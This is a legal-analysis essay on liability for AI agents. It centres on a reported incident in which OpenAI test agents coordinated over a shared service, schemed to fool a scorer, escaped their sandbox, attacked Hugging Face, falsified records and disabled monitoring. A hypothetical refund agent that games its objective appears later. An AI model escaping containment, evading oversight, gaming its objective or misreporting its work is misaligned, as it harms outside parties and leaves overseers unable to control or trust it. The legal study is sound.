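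OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used a shared internal service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way, so they began looking for ways to fool it. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

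METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. It also found that OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to beat, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the other agents on the board.

This evidence is limited because METR had to rely on an OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts, and that model made mistakes. About 7% of the agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. The broad sequence of events is less doubtful because it matches the technical report that OpenAI published the same day. According to that report, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, took passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

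OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure accurately how well its models could hack. Neither report suggests that anyone there wanted an attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the test.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The table summarizes the warnings and responses in OpenAI's report.

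| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on the shared service and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym test | An alert led staff to the message board, but they decided the test need not stop |
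| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Staff restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face and stop the tests |

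OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Even if true, this is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI has a better argument about the repairs. Staff did not simply ignore the takeover, and the agents later escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw, which makes it harder to call the July restart reckless. This does less to explain why nobody was watching closely enough to notice a three-day attack by agents that had already escaped. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week afterwards.

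### What carries over to released products

The test lacked the standing instructions, automated review and filters against high-risk hacking that OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR did not investigate this, but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An ordinary customer therefore probably could not have caused the same attack by accident.

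The tendency to cheat when a task is impossible is more likely to carry over to customers' agents. The first incident in OpenAI's account began with a task unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the links in it. After searching at length for a solution, it tried to break through the service's restrictions to reach the internet. Customers' agents will also encounter dead links and missing files. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and customers want those qualities too. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with safeguards on.

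This case differs legally from the strict liability claims over ChatGPT, which depend on a defective product, because OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. Hugging Face also took no part in the test and had no chance to read a warning or agree to the risk.

### California's allegations

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's main business. He relies on the state's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

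California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. That allegation concerns what OpenAI knew about its models and safeguards, and does not amount to a claim that anyone knew an attack on Hugging Face was practically certain.

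Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. An employee who understood a warning and ignored it may have been reckless, while one who missed it was at most negligent. The 27 June decision could be either, depending on what the staff on duty understood about the message board.

The complaint is less persuasive where it criticizes OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards during testing, because a developer needs to know what a model can do without safeguards to decide which ones to build. The stronger criticism is that a company that removes one layer of protection for a test should strengthen the others, especially the barrier around the test and the monitoring inside it.

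California defines a nuisance broadly enough to include conduct that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A public nuisance is one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger, even though their aim was to sell paint and they did not intend to poison children. California courts have also allowed nuisance claims based on carelessness.

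Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a networked computer. OpenAI could reply that the attack affected a small number of organizations and is over, and that a risk of future attacks is not yet an interference with a public right. The state's best answer is that the attack was not isolated. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the incidents the state describes involved a repository of software packages, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

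The total does not show how many of these incidents harmed anyone, and "lost control" could cover anything from a forbidden message to a serious intrusion. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give him detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. A court will probably need those details to decide whether there is a continuing danger.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary fraud, because the state has to show that people were likely to be misled but not that the company meant to mislead them. The FTC's test for deception doesn't require intent either.

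Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the specific allegation that OpenAI did not build the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. A promise of constant oversight is easier to disprove than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, and a week's delay in discovering an attack by 700 agents is good evidence that oversight was not constant.

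OpenAI may argue that few people chose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. That argument could make its statements seem less important to customers, but the attorney general does not have to prove that any particular customer relied on them.

Both claims depend on which warnings OpenAI's employees had, what precautions they took and what the company promised, not on what the agents intended. California's case is therefore just as strong if METR is wrong and the agents were mainly looking for answers. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." California law already bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

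### Penalties, profits and court orders

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the surrender of profits. Headwaters Wire reports that he seeks the penalties from each of the two defendants separately.

As in New Mexico, the total penalty will depend on what counts as a violation. If a court treated the 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it instead counted one million Californians whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the maximum would be $5 billion. The second method fits a deception claim better, because the law punishes the misleading statement, not the escape.

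The claim for profits resembles the order in *Boardman*, but Boardman had to account for his profit because he was a fiduciary, and OpenAI owed Hugging Face no fiduciary duty. California's attorney general can instead rely on a statute, in force since 2024, that allows the state to recover profits from unfair competition even when those profits did not come from identifiable victims.

Those profits will be difficult to identify because OpenAI sold nothing in the test. A court could try to estimate what the company saved by spending too little on containment and monitoring, or how much it earned from customers who believed its safety promises. The savings are more closely connected to the attack but may be small. The revenue could be very large, but most customers presumably paid for a useful chatbot, and a court would have to decide how much of their money the promises brought in.

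An injunction is more practical here than it was against Meta in New Mexico. Judge Biedscheid could not easily order a company to give more weight to teenagers' wellbeing, but a judge can order OpenAI to keep test agents off the internet or to stop a test after an alert. OpenAI will probably argue that it has already fixed the problem, since it says it removed ExploitGym, cut off the test systems' network access and locked away the research model. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI reported another problem in October, in which agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

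### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system to recognize when agents depart from its instructions. He also said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Public reports of the suit do not mention a formal court response from OpenAI.

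The argument that every lab has the same problem is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a much weaker defence to carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If every major lab knew that its agents might escape, it is also harder for any one of them to claim surprise.

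### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its best-known offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly broke into another organization's systems in this way would certainly have committed a crime. But Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* observes that the Act requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

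A person can still commit this crime through software. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers without permission, and the statute did not require him to intend the damage. OpenAI also built software to break into computers, but it meant the agents to attack only targets inside the test. It therefore did not intend the unauthorized access itself, whereas Morris admitted that he did.

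A prosecutor might try to use the agents' written reasoning instead. A company can be criminally liable when an employee breaks the law on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. If 700 employees had written that an attack was outside their instructions and joined it anyway, their messages would be powerful evidence. But this rule attributes a person's crime to a company, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can commit one. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the company's exposure under the Act as an open question.

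Basing criminal liability on an agent's reasoning would also create a practical problem. A developer could lower its legal risk by training agents to write innocent explanations for what they do, which would make the agents no safer and much harder to monitor.

A future case could be easier to prosecute if managers were practically certain that their agents would leave a test and attack somebody, but ran the test anyway. A prosecutor could then argue that they intended the access. Knowingly taking a risk would only be recklessness, which is not enough for unauthorized access under the Act. Legal experts cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* therefore expect companies that sue over such attacks to rely mostly on negligence.

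### Newer AI laws that leave testing out

California's law on the most powerful AI models, in force since January 2026, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED reports that developers must notify the state only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This helps explain why Bonta relied on much older and more general statutes.

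Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research in the EU's AI Act also covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase seems to refer to planned trials, though, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents in a sealed environment.

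An exemption makes sense while a test affects only the company running it, but is much harder to justify once the test reaches somebody else's computers. Even if the exemption applies, it removes only the duties in the AI Act, so Hugging Face or another victim could still sue for negligence.

### What later developers can call unforeseeable

Negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, but not the exact way it happened. California can argue that this requirement is met if OpenAI could have foreseen that agents skilled at hacking might escape and enter other people's systems, even if it could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face through a particular flaw.

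There was good evidence of that risk before the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, and on 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that while at OpenAI he had worked on what would happen when models could "reward-hack their way through the infrastructure" around them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour at all the major AI companies.

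The number of agents matters as well. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one agent in 10,000 will find a way out of a test and use it. Someone who tries ten agents will almost certainly see nothing wrong. If the company launches 20,000, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If the agents can also exchange messages, one that escapes may show hundreds of others how to do it. A developer that tests a few agents and finds no problem therefore has little basis for calling an escape unforeseeable in a group of thousands.

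METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure does not predict how agents with ordinary tasks would behave. But it makes it much harder to treat the first escape as one agent's isolated fault.

METR published its findings on 26 August 2026, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July. But the findings, along with reports of similar incidents at other companies, affect what a court can expect from now on of companies that run large groups of agents. Cohen and colleagues note that within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during hacking tests. Meta later made a similar admission, according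 to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

A company that launches thousands of agents with a shared service and no live monitoring can no longer plausibly say that nobody could have predicted an escape. Because an escape is foreseeable, the company is responsible for taking care to prevent one. It could still defend itself against a negligence claim by proving that it took reasonable precautions and the agents got past them.

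OpenAI's disclosures also increase its legal risk. The most detailed evidence that the company had early warnings comes from its own report, much as Meta's research helped the plaintiffs who sued Meta. METR recognized this problem during its investigation and wrote that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers to examine serious incidents. It said this concern had influenced some of its editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

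## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

OpenAI built and trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it also ran the test, so California had little difficulty choosing whom to sue. Most AI systems involve more parties. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it for a particular job, and a third may use it to deal with customers, whose requests also affect what it does. Scholars disagree about how the law should divide responsibility among these parties when the system does harm that none of them wanted.

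### A refund agent that refuses too often

Suppose a developer sells shops an AI agent that decides refund claims. The developer tuned the agent to keep payouts low, as a proxy for catching invalid claims. A retailer buys the agent and lets it decide every claim without human review. In one year, customers make 40,000 valid claims, and the agent refuses 2,000 of them, worth $60 each.

Customers lose $60 on each of the 2,000 refused claims, or $120,000 in total, and the retailer keeps the money. The agent refused 800 of the 10,000 valid claims from non-native English speakers (8%) and 1,200 of the 30,000 from other customers (4%). The gap is about 16 standard deviations, too large for chance to explain. Perhaps the agent learned that people who write less fluent English seldom argue with a refusal. Nobody at either company intended this, and nobody knows about it until a monitoring report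 reaches the retailer at the end of the third month.

### Hilbert's layers of human choice

Hilbert's theory begins with the choice of an objective. He divides the life of an AI system into five layers and holds the people who make deliberate choices at each layer responsible for what those choices contribute to the result.

| Layer | Who chooses | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Developer and its investors | Reward low payouts |
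| Training | Developer | Pick the past claims that the agent learns from |
| Deployment | Retailer | Let the agent decide alone |
| Use | Customer | Submit an honest claim |
| Oversight | Retailer | Read the monitoring report, or ignore it |

At each layer, a court would ask whether it can attribute the choice to a particular party, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility that party should bear. A party's share grows with how specifically it aimed at the harmful output. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chooses the odds but not which number comes up. Likewise, the refund agent's developer set the odds of a refusal through training but did not pick out any customer.

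This makes it hard for either company to put all the blame on the other or on the software. It doesn't determine each company's share, a gap Hilbert acknowledges. He suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, which makes each company that contributed to the pollution prove how small its part was. Another model is the federal vaccine fund, paid for by a tax on every dose. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury.

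Hilbert has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and he treats the case law as more settled than it is. For example, he writes that a court held a company liable in the Workday case, but the judge had only allowed the claims to go ahead.

He also says that the chain of human choices is "never broken". In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human whom a court could find, question and replace. The law has treated some nonhuman things as persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders in that position. Both writers could be right, since a person may have made every relevant choice and still be impossible to find. The refund agent doesn't pose this problem, because both companies can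 be identified and found.

### Choosing an objective is not intending its side effects

The title of Hilbert's paper says that responsibility flows where intention goes, and he calls an AI system's output "a composite of layered human intents". But people can intend an objective without intending its consequences. The developer wanted low payouts but did not want the agent to refuse valid claims, and it had no view about non-native speakers.

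Hilbert relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's correct claim that people cannot deny intending the means they take to their ends. But here the agent found the means, and the developer never took them. A creditor who tells a debt collector "get the money, and don't tell me how" may have accepted whatever the collector does, but somebody who never imagined the method has not chosen it. In *War and Murder*, the essay that Hilbert quotes, Anscombe criticizes people who pass off their means as side effects, but she also defends the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee, so her view supports this objection more than it supports Hilbert's theory.

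Hilbert replies that liability does not require anyone to have intended the specific output, only that deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. He includes reward hacking among the foreseeable categories. But liability then depends on foreseeability, as it does in ordinary negligence law, and intention adds little. His layers remain a useful checklist of the people who might have been careless, but they do not help a plaintiff under a rule that requires intent, such as the one under which Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination against Workday failed.

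He also argues that when a system serves a human goal in an unexpected way, whoever set the goal becomes more responsible. That seems right only if they should have expected something of the kind.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) say that AI programs, at least current ones, lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention could let companies escape liability by using software. They suggest that the law could either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intentions and hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care.

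A company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. If it uses AI to do a fiduciary's job, it must meet a fiduciary's standard, and courts would probably hold the trust company whose software favoured banks that paid commission to that standard. According to Ayres and Balkin, people can be liable for what a program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to others when they should know that it may cause harm. The first two grounds apply to the retailer, and the last two apply to the developer.

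Ayres and Balkin base their justification on the reasons for requiring a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a man who sent threatening messages online had some awareness of how others would take them, because it feared that people would otherwise hold back from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But a developer that had to pay damages for every false statement about a politician might train its chatbot to avoid politicians altogether. Ayres and Balkin reduce this problem by asking only for reasonable precautions, such as testing, filters and warnings.

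In the refund agent's case, either remedy would subject the retailer to a stricter law for using software than for using staff. A rule against intentional discrimination would not cover human clerks who carelessly refused more claims from non-native speakers. The same disparity might break that rule if the agent caused it and a court either presumed that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its refusals or asked only whether the retailer had been careless. One can defend the stricter treatment because software makes the same mistake 2,000 times, but that argument differs from the one about liberty.

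*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more selective approach. Courts would weigh several factors to decide when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Gervais and Nay cite experiments in which agents persisted in goals and developed strategies. Their approach could distinguish an agent that misreads poor English from one that works out who gives up easily. It would also make lawsuits longer, since experts would have to argue about what the agent was doing.

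### The case for negligence, and its gap

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan also prefers an objective standard and argues at length that it should be negligence. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care to protect everyone they might foreseeably hurt. It therefore covers harm from internal tests, stolen models and free releases, which product liability often does not cover because the developer has not sold anything. The events behind California's complaint against OpenAI are an example.

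The article casts doubt on one of the routes Ayres and Balkin describe, which is to treat an AI agent like an employee whose wrongs the employer must pay for. Suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots something that suggests they are suicidal. A week later, they ask a different model on the same website about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model's answer was not careless, because the model had no information about the first conversation, but the company might still be at fault for not passing the warning on. Hilbert's layers deal with this case better because they direct attention to how people set up the whole service.

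Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has a serious gap, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". People generally have a duty to take care not to injure others physically, but they have a duty to avoid causing others financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, without other evidence of what the developer did wrong.

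It is unclear whether this would help the 2,000 customers. A clerk who told people that their valid claims were invalid would be committing fraud if he knew the claims were valid, but only making a mistake if he had misread them. To decide which case the agent resembles, a court has to ask what the agent "knew", which is the kind of question an objective standard was supposed to avoid.

Liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a concern METR raised after its work at OpenAI. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to tort law can fix this, and that government bodies or neutral experts have to check the most advanced systems before anyone gets hurt.

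### Harm that remains after reasonable care

Strict liability makes a company pay even for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented, which negligence law leaves victims to bear. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI models, and Gabriel Weil, who argues for both strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. An economic argument for strict liability is that it makes companies consider whether to do something dangerous at all, as well as how carefully to do it.

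Suppose a test of hacking agents is worth $4 million to a developer. Proper containment costs $2 million and still leaves outsiders with an expected loss of $3 million. Under negligence, a developer that contains the test properly owes nothing for that loss, so it gains 4 − 2 = $2 million and runs the test. Including the outsiders' loss, the test has a net value of 4 − 2 − 3 = −$1 million. Strict liability makes the developer pay the $3 million, so it cancels the test.

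Ramakrishnan worries mainly about benefits that go to other people. If the test also reveals flaws whose repair is worth $5 million to other companies, it has a net gain of $4 million and should go ahead. Under strict liability the developer still cancels it, because the developer must pay for the harm to outsiders but can't charge for the benefit. A grant could correct this, but someone would first have to estimate the benefit. Strict liability also can't compensate victims once the company runs out of money, unless the law requires companies to carry insurance. American nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance pool. Hilbert suggests this pool as a model for cases where it is hard to prove how much each company contributed to the harm.

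How much harm would happen even if everyone took care is partly a factual question. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which models scored from 0% to 90% for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Differences that large suggest developers can prevent a good deal of this harm if they try, so negligence law can deal with much of it. The argument for strict liability is stronger when agents might break out of a well-built test and attack strangers, who get little from the test and cannot protect themselves by declining to use the product.

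The refund errors were easy to prevent. Suppose the agent also correctly refused 10,000 invalid claims, so that one refusal in six was wrong. Checking 300 random refusals at $5 each would have cost $1,500 and found about 50 mistakes.

### When the agent cannot be bribed or watched

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives reasons to doubt the liability proposals' assumption that a company under legal pressure can make its agents behave. The law and economics of human agents depend on incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A salesperson works harder for a bonus and fears losing their job, but an AI agent does not value money or freedom unless somebody trains it to. Training it to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that fiduciary law exists to control, and an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

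Monitoring is difficult because the agents work faster than people can read. If a company uses them for jobs they do better than people, its staff may also be unable to judge the results. A company can use other AI systems as monitors, but those can fail in the same ways as the agents. But software can keep a much fuller record of its work than a human employee would, and researchers can experiment on the software.

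Kolt thinks human agents usually cause trouble through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. The refund agent fits neither description well, because it has no interests of its own to put first and is good at the job its engineers set, which was to keep payouts low.

Liability is still useful, because the fine only has to deter the retailer, which can switch the agent off. But the limits of monitoring affect the choice between negligence and strict liability. If even good monitoring misses most of what agents do, a company can take reasonable care and still cause a lot of harm, and negligence law would leave its victims uncompensated. A court could avoid this by holding that it was careless to use an agent nobody could monitor, but judges may be reluctant to say so about a product that every competitor uses.

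### California's ban on blaming the machine

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he had not asked for it before flying. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts.

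The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Legislators ruled out this defence even though the committee's staff had found no case in which it had succeeded. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Business groups had complained that the bill might bar defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. Senators amended it that September, and the final text lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim.

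The statute is therefore narrower than it sounds, because it prevents a developer from arguing that "the agent did it" but not that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The second argument was always the better one in a negligence case. The retailer can also blame the developer's tuning, and the developer can blame the retailer for never checking a refusal. Hilbert would probably welcome this, since it directs the court's attention to what people chose. But the statute has no rule for dividing the blame or for cases where nobody was careless.

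### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data not used for work. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

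The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, according to the European Parliament. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
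- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut each presumption. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* points out that breaking the AI Act's safety duties may trigger the presumption about safety rules against a developer. The malfunction presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, and Hilbert recommends a similar shift in the burden of proof for models that outsiders cannot inspect.

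Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if it came from software or updates within their control. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is the clearest statement in any of these laws about liability for harmful behaviour that no engineer chose.

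A manufacturer can still escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. The manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter. After years of published research on reward hacking and sycophancy, a developer would struggle to argue that either was undiscoverable.

A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. But it is strictly liable for harm to people and not for money they lose, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The directive's preamble also states that discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. *Agents IA* reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

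A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament now disagree about reviving it. The recent attacks by AI agents have also raised the question of who pays for harm during testing. Jahangir (2026) discussed this in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, a member of the Parliament who wants new rules.

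### Who owes what for the refunds

The table gives the likely position before anyone has read the monitoring report. It simplifies, because the details vary from place to place.

| Body of law | Developer | Retailer | Where it does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | May owe the retailer for a faulty agent | Owes each customer $60 | Customers usually have no contract with the developer |
| Consumer protection | Probably not liable to customers | Probably liable for telling them their claims were invalid | Large penalties may require knowledge |
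| Negligence | Usually owes customers no duty | Usually owes no separate duty | Purely financial losses |
| Product liability | Not liable | Not liable | Lost money and discrimination |
| Discrimination | Harder to reach than the retailer | Depends on whether the law requires intent | Places where only intent counts |
| Fiduciary law | Not liable | Not liable | Companies that never undertook to act for the customer |

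Contract law is the simplest route. The retailer promised refunds and did not pay them, so it doesn't matter what anyone intended or knew. But few people will sue over $60, and many shops' terms forbid group claims. Consumer regulators are better placed to act. In Europe, one false statement to one customer can be enough for them to do so, as in the case of the Hungarian cable company, and this retailer made 2,000 false statements.

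The customers made honest claims, so none of them bears any responsibility. A customer who forged a receipt or hid instructions to the agent in a message would bear some. How responsibility is split between the two companies depends largely on their contract, and software sellers often cap what they will pay.

The disparity is harder to remedy than the lost money. The main federal law against discrimination by businesses open to the public covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but not most shops. California's Unruh Act covers shops and protects people on the basis of their primary language, but it generally requires intent. A plaintiff could try the argument from *Liapes* if the agent used fluency as an input, since software that sorts people by language is not neutral. The argument is much less certain if the agent only learned to react to spelling mistakes. Lin's ruling that a vendor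 can be an employer's agent depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it would not automatically apply to a company that sells refund software.

European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination in the sale of goods and services based on ethnic origin, but not language, so claimants would have to show that the refusals put people of particular ethnic origins at a disadvantage. The retailer would then have to justify its practice, which would be difficult if it could have translated every claim into plain English before the agent read it. It might argue that the difference was small because it approved 92% of non-native speakers' valid claims and 96% of everyone else's, but non-native speakers were still twice as likely to lose money they were owed.

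Product liability could apply if the agent caused physical damage. Suppose it told a customer that a faulty heater was safe to keep, and the heater burned down their house. In Europe, the customer could bring a claim against the agent's manufacturer as well as the heater's.

### What the report changes in month three

If claims arrive evenly through the year, the agent will have wrongly refused 500 people a total of $30,000 by the time the report arrives. If the retailer does nothing, the agent will wrongly refuse another 1,500 people, including 600 non-native speakers, a total of $90,000.

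The retailer owes $60 under its contracts for each valid claim in both March and October, regardless of the report. The false refusals were probably already unlawful under consumer law, but the retailer's knowledge can now increase the penalty. In the United States, if the refusals break a specific FTC rule, that knowledge may allow a penalty that was not available before.

Fraud also becomes a realistic claim. The retailer does not know which refusals are false, but if it knows that one in six is and keeps sending them, it is at least reckless about whether they are true. Each customer would still have to show that they believed the refusal and gave up because of it. In California, a successful fraud claim can lead to punitive damages, but a claim for breach of contract cannot.

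The report may make less difference to liability for discrimination. If managers read that the agent refuses non-native speakers twice as often and keep it because it is cheap, a rule like *Feeney*'s still protects them. It doesn't protect them if they keep the agent because these customers rarely complain. If whoever designs the report includes only the overall error rate of 5%, managers won't learn about the disparity from it.

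In Hilbert's account, the retailer's share grows once it has the report, because the retailer is responsible for the oversight layer. Suppose a court puts 60% of the responsibility on the developer for the first three months and 20% afterwards. The developer then owes 0.6 × $30,000 + 0.2 × $90,000 = $36,000, and the retailer owes $84,000. None of the theories explains why the figures should be 60 and 20 rather than 50 and 10, so the court would have to rely on its judgement, as juries do when they divide fault after a car accident.

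The developer may know nothing about the report. If it has sold the same agent to 50 other shops, their customers are probably losing money in the same way, and only the developer could correct the tuning for all of them. It could require every shop to send it such reports, though the reports would also give plaintiffs evidence of what it knew.
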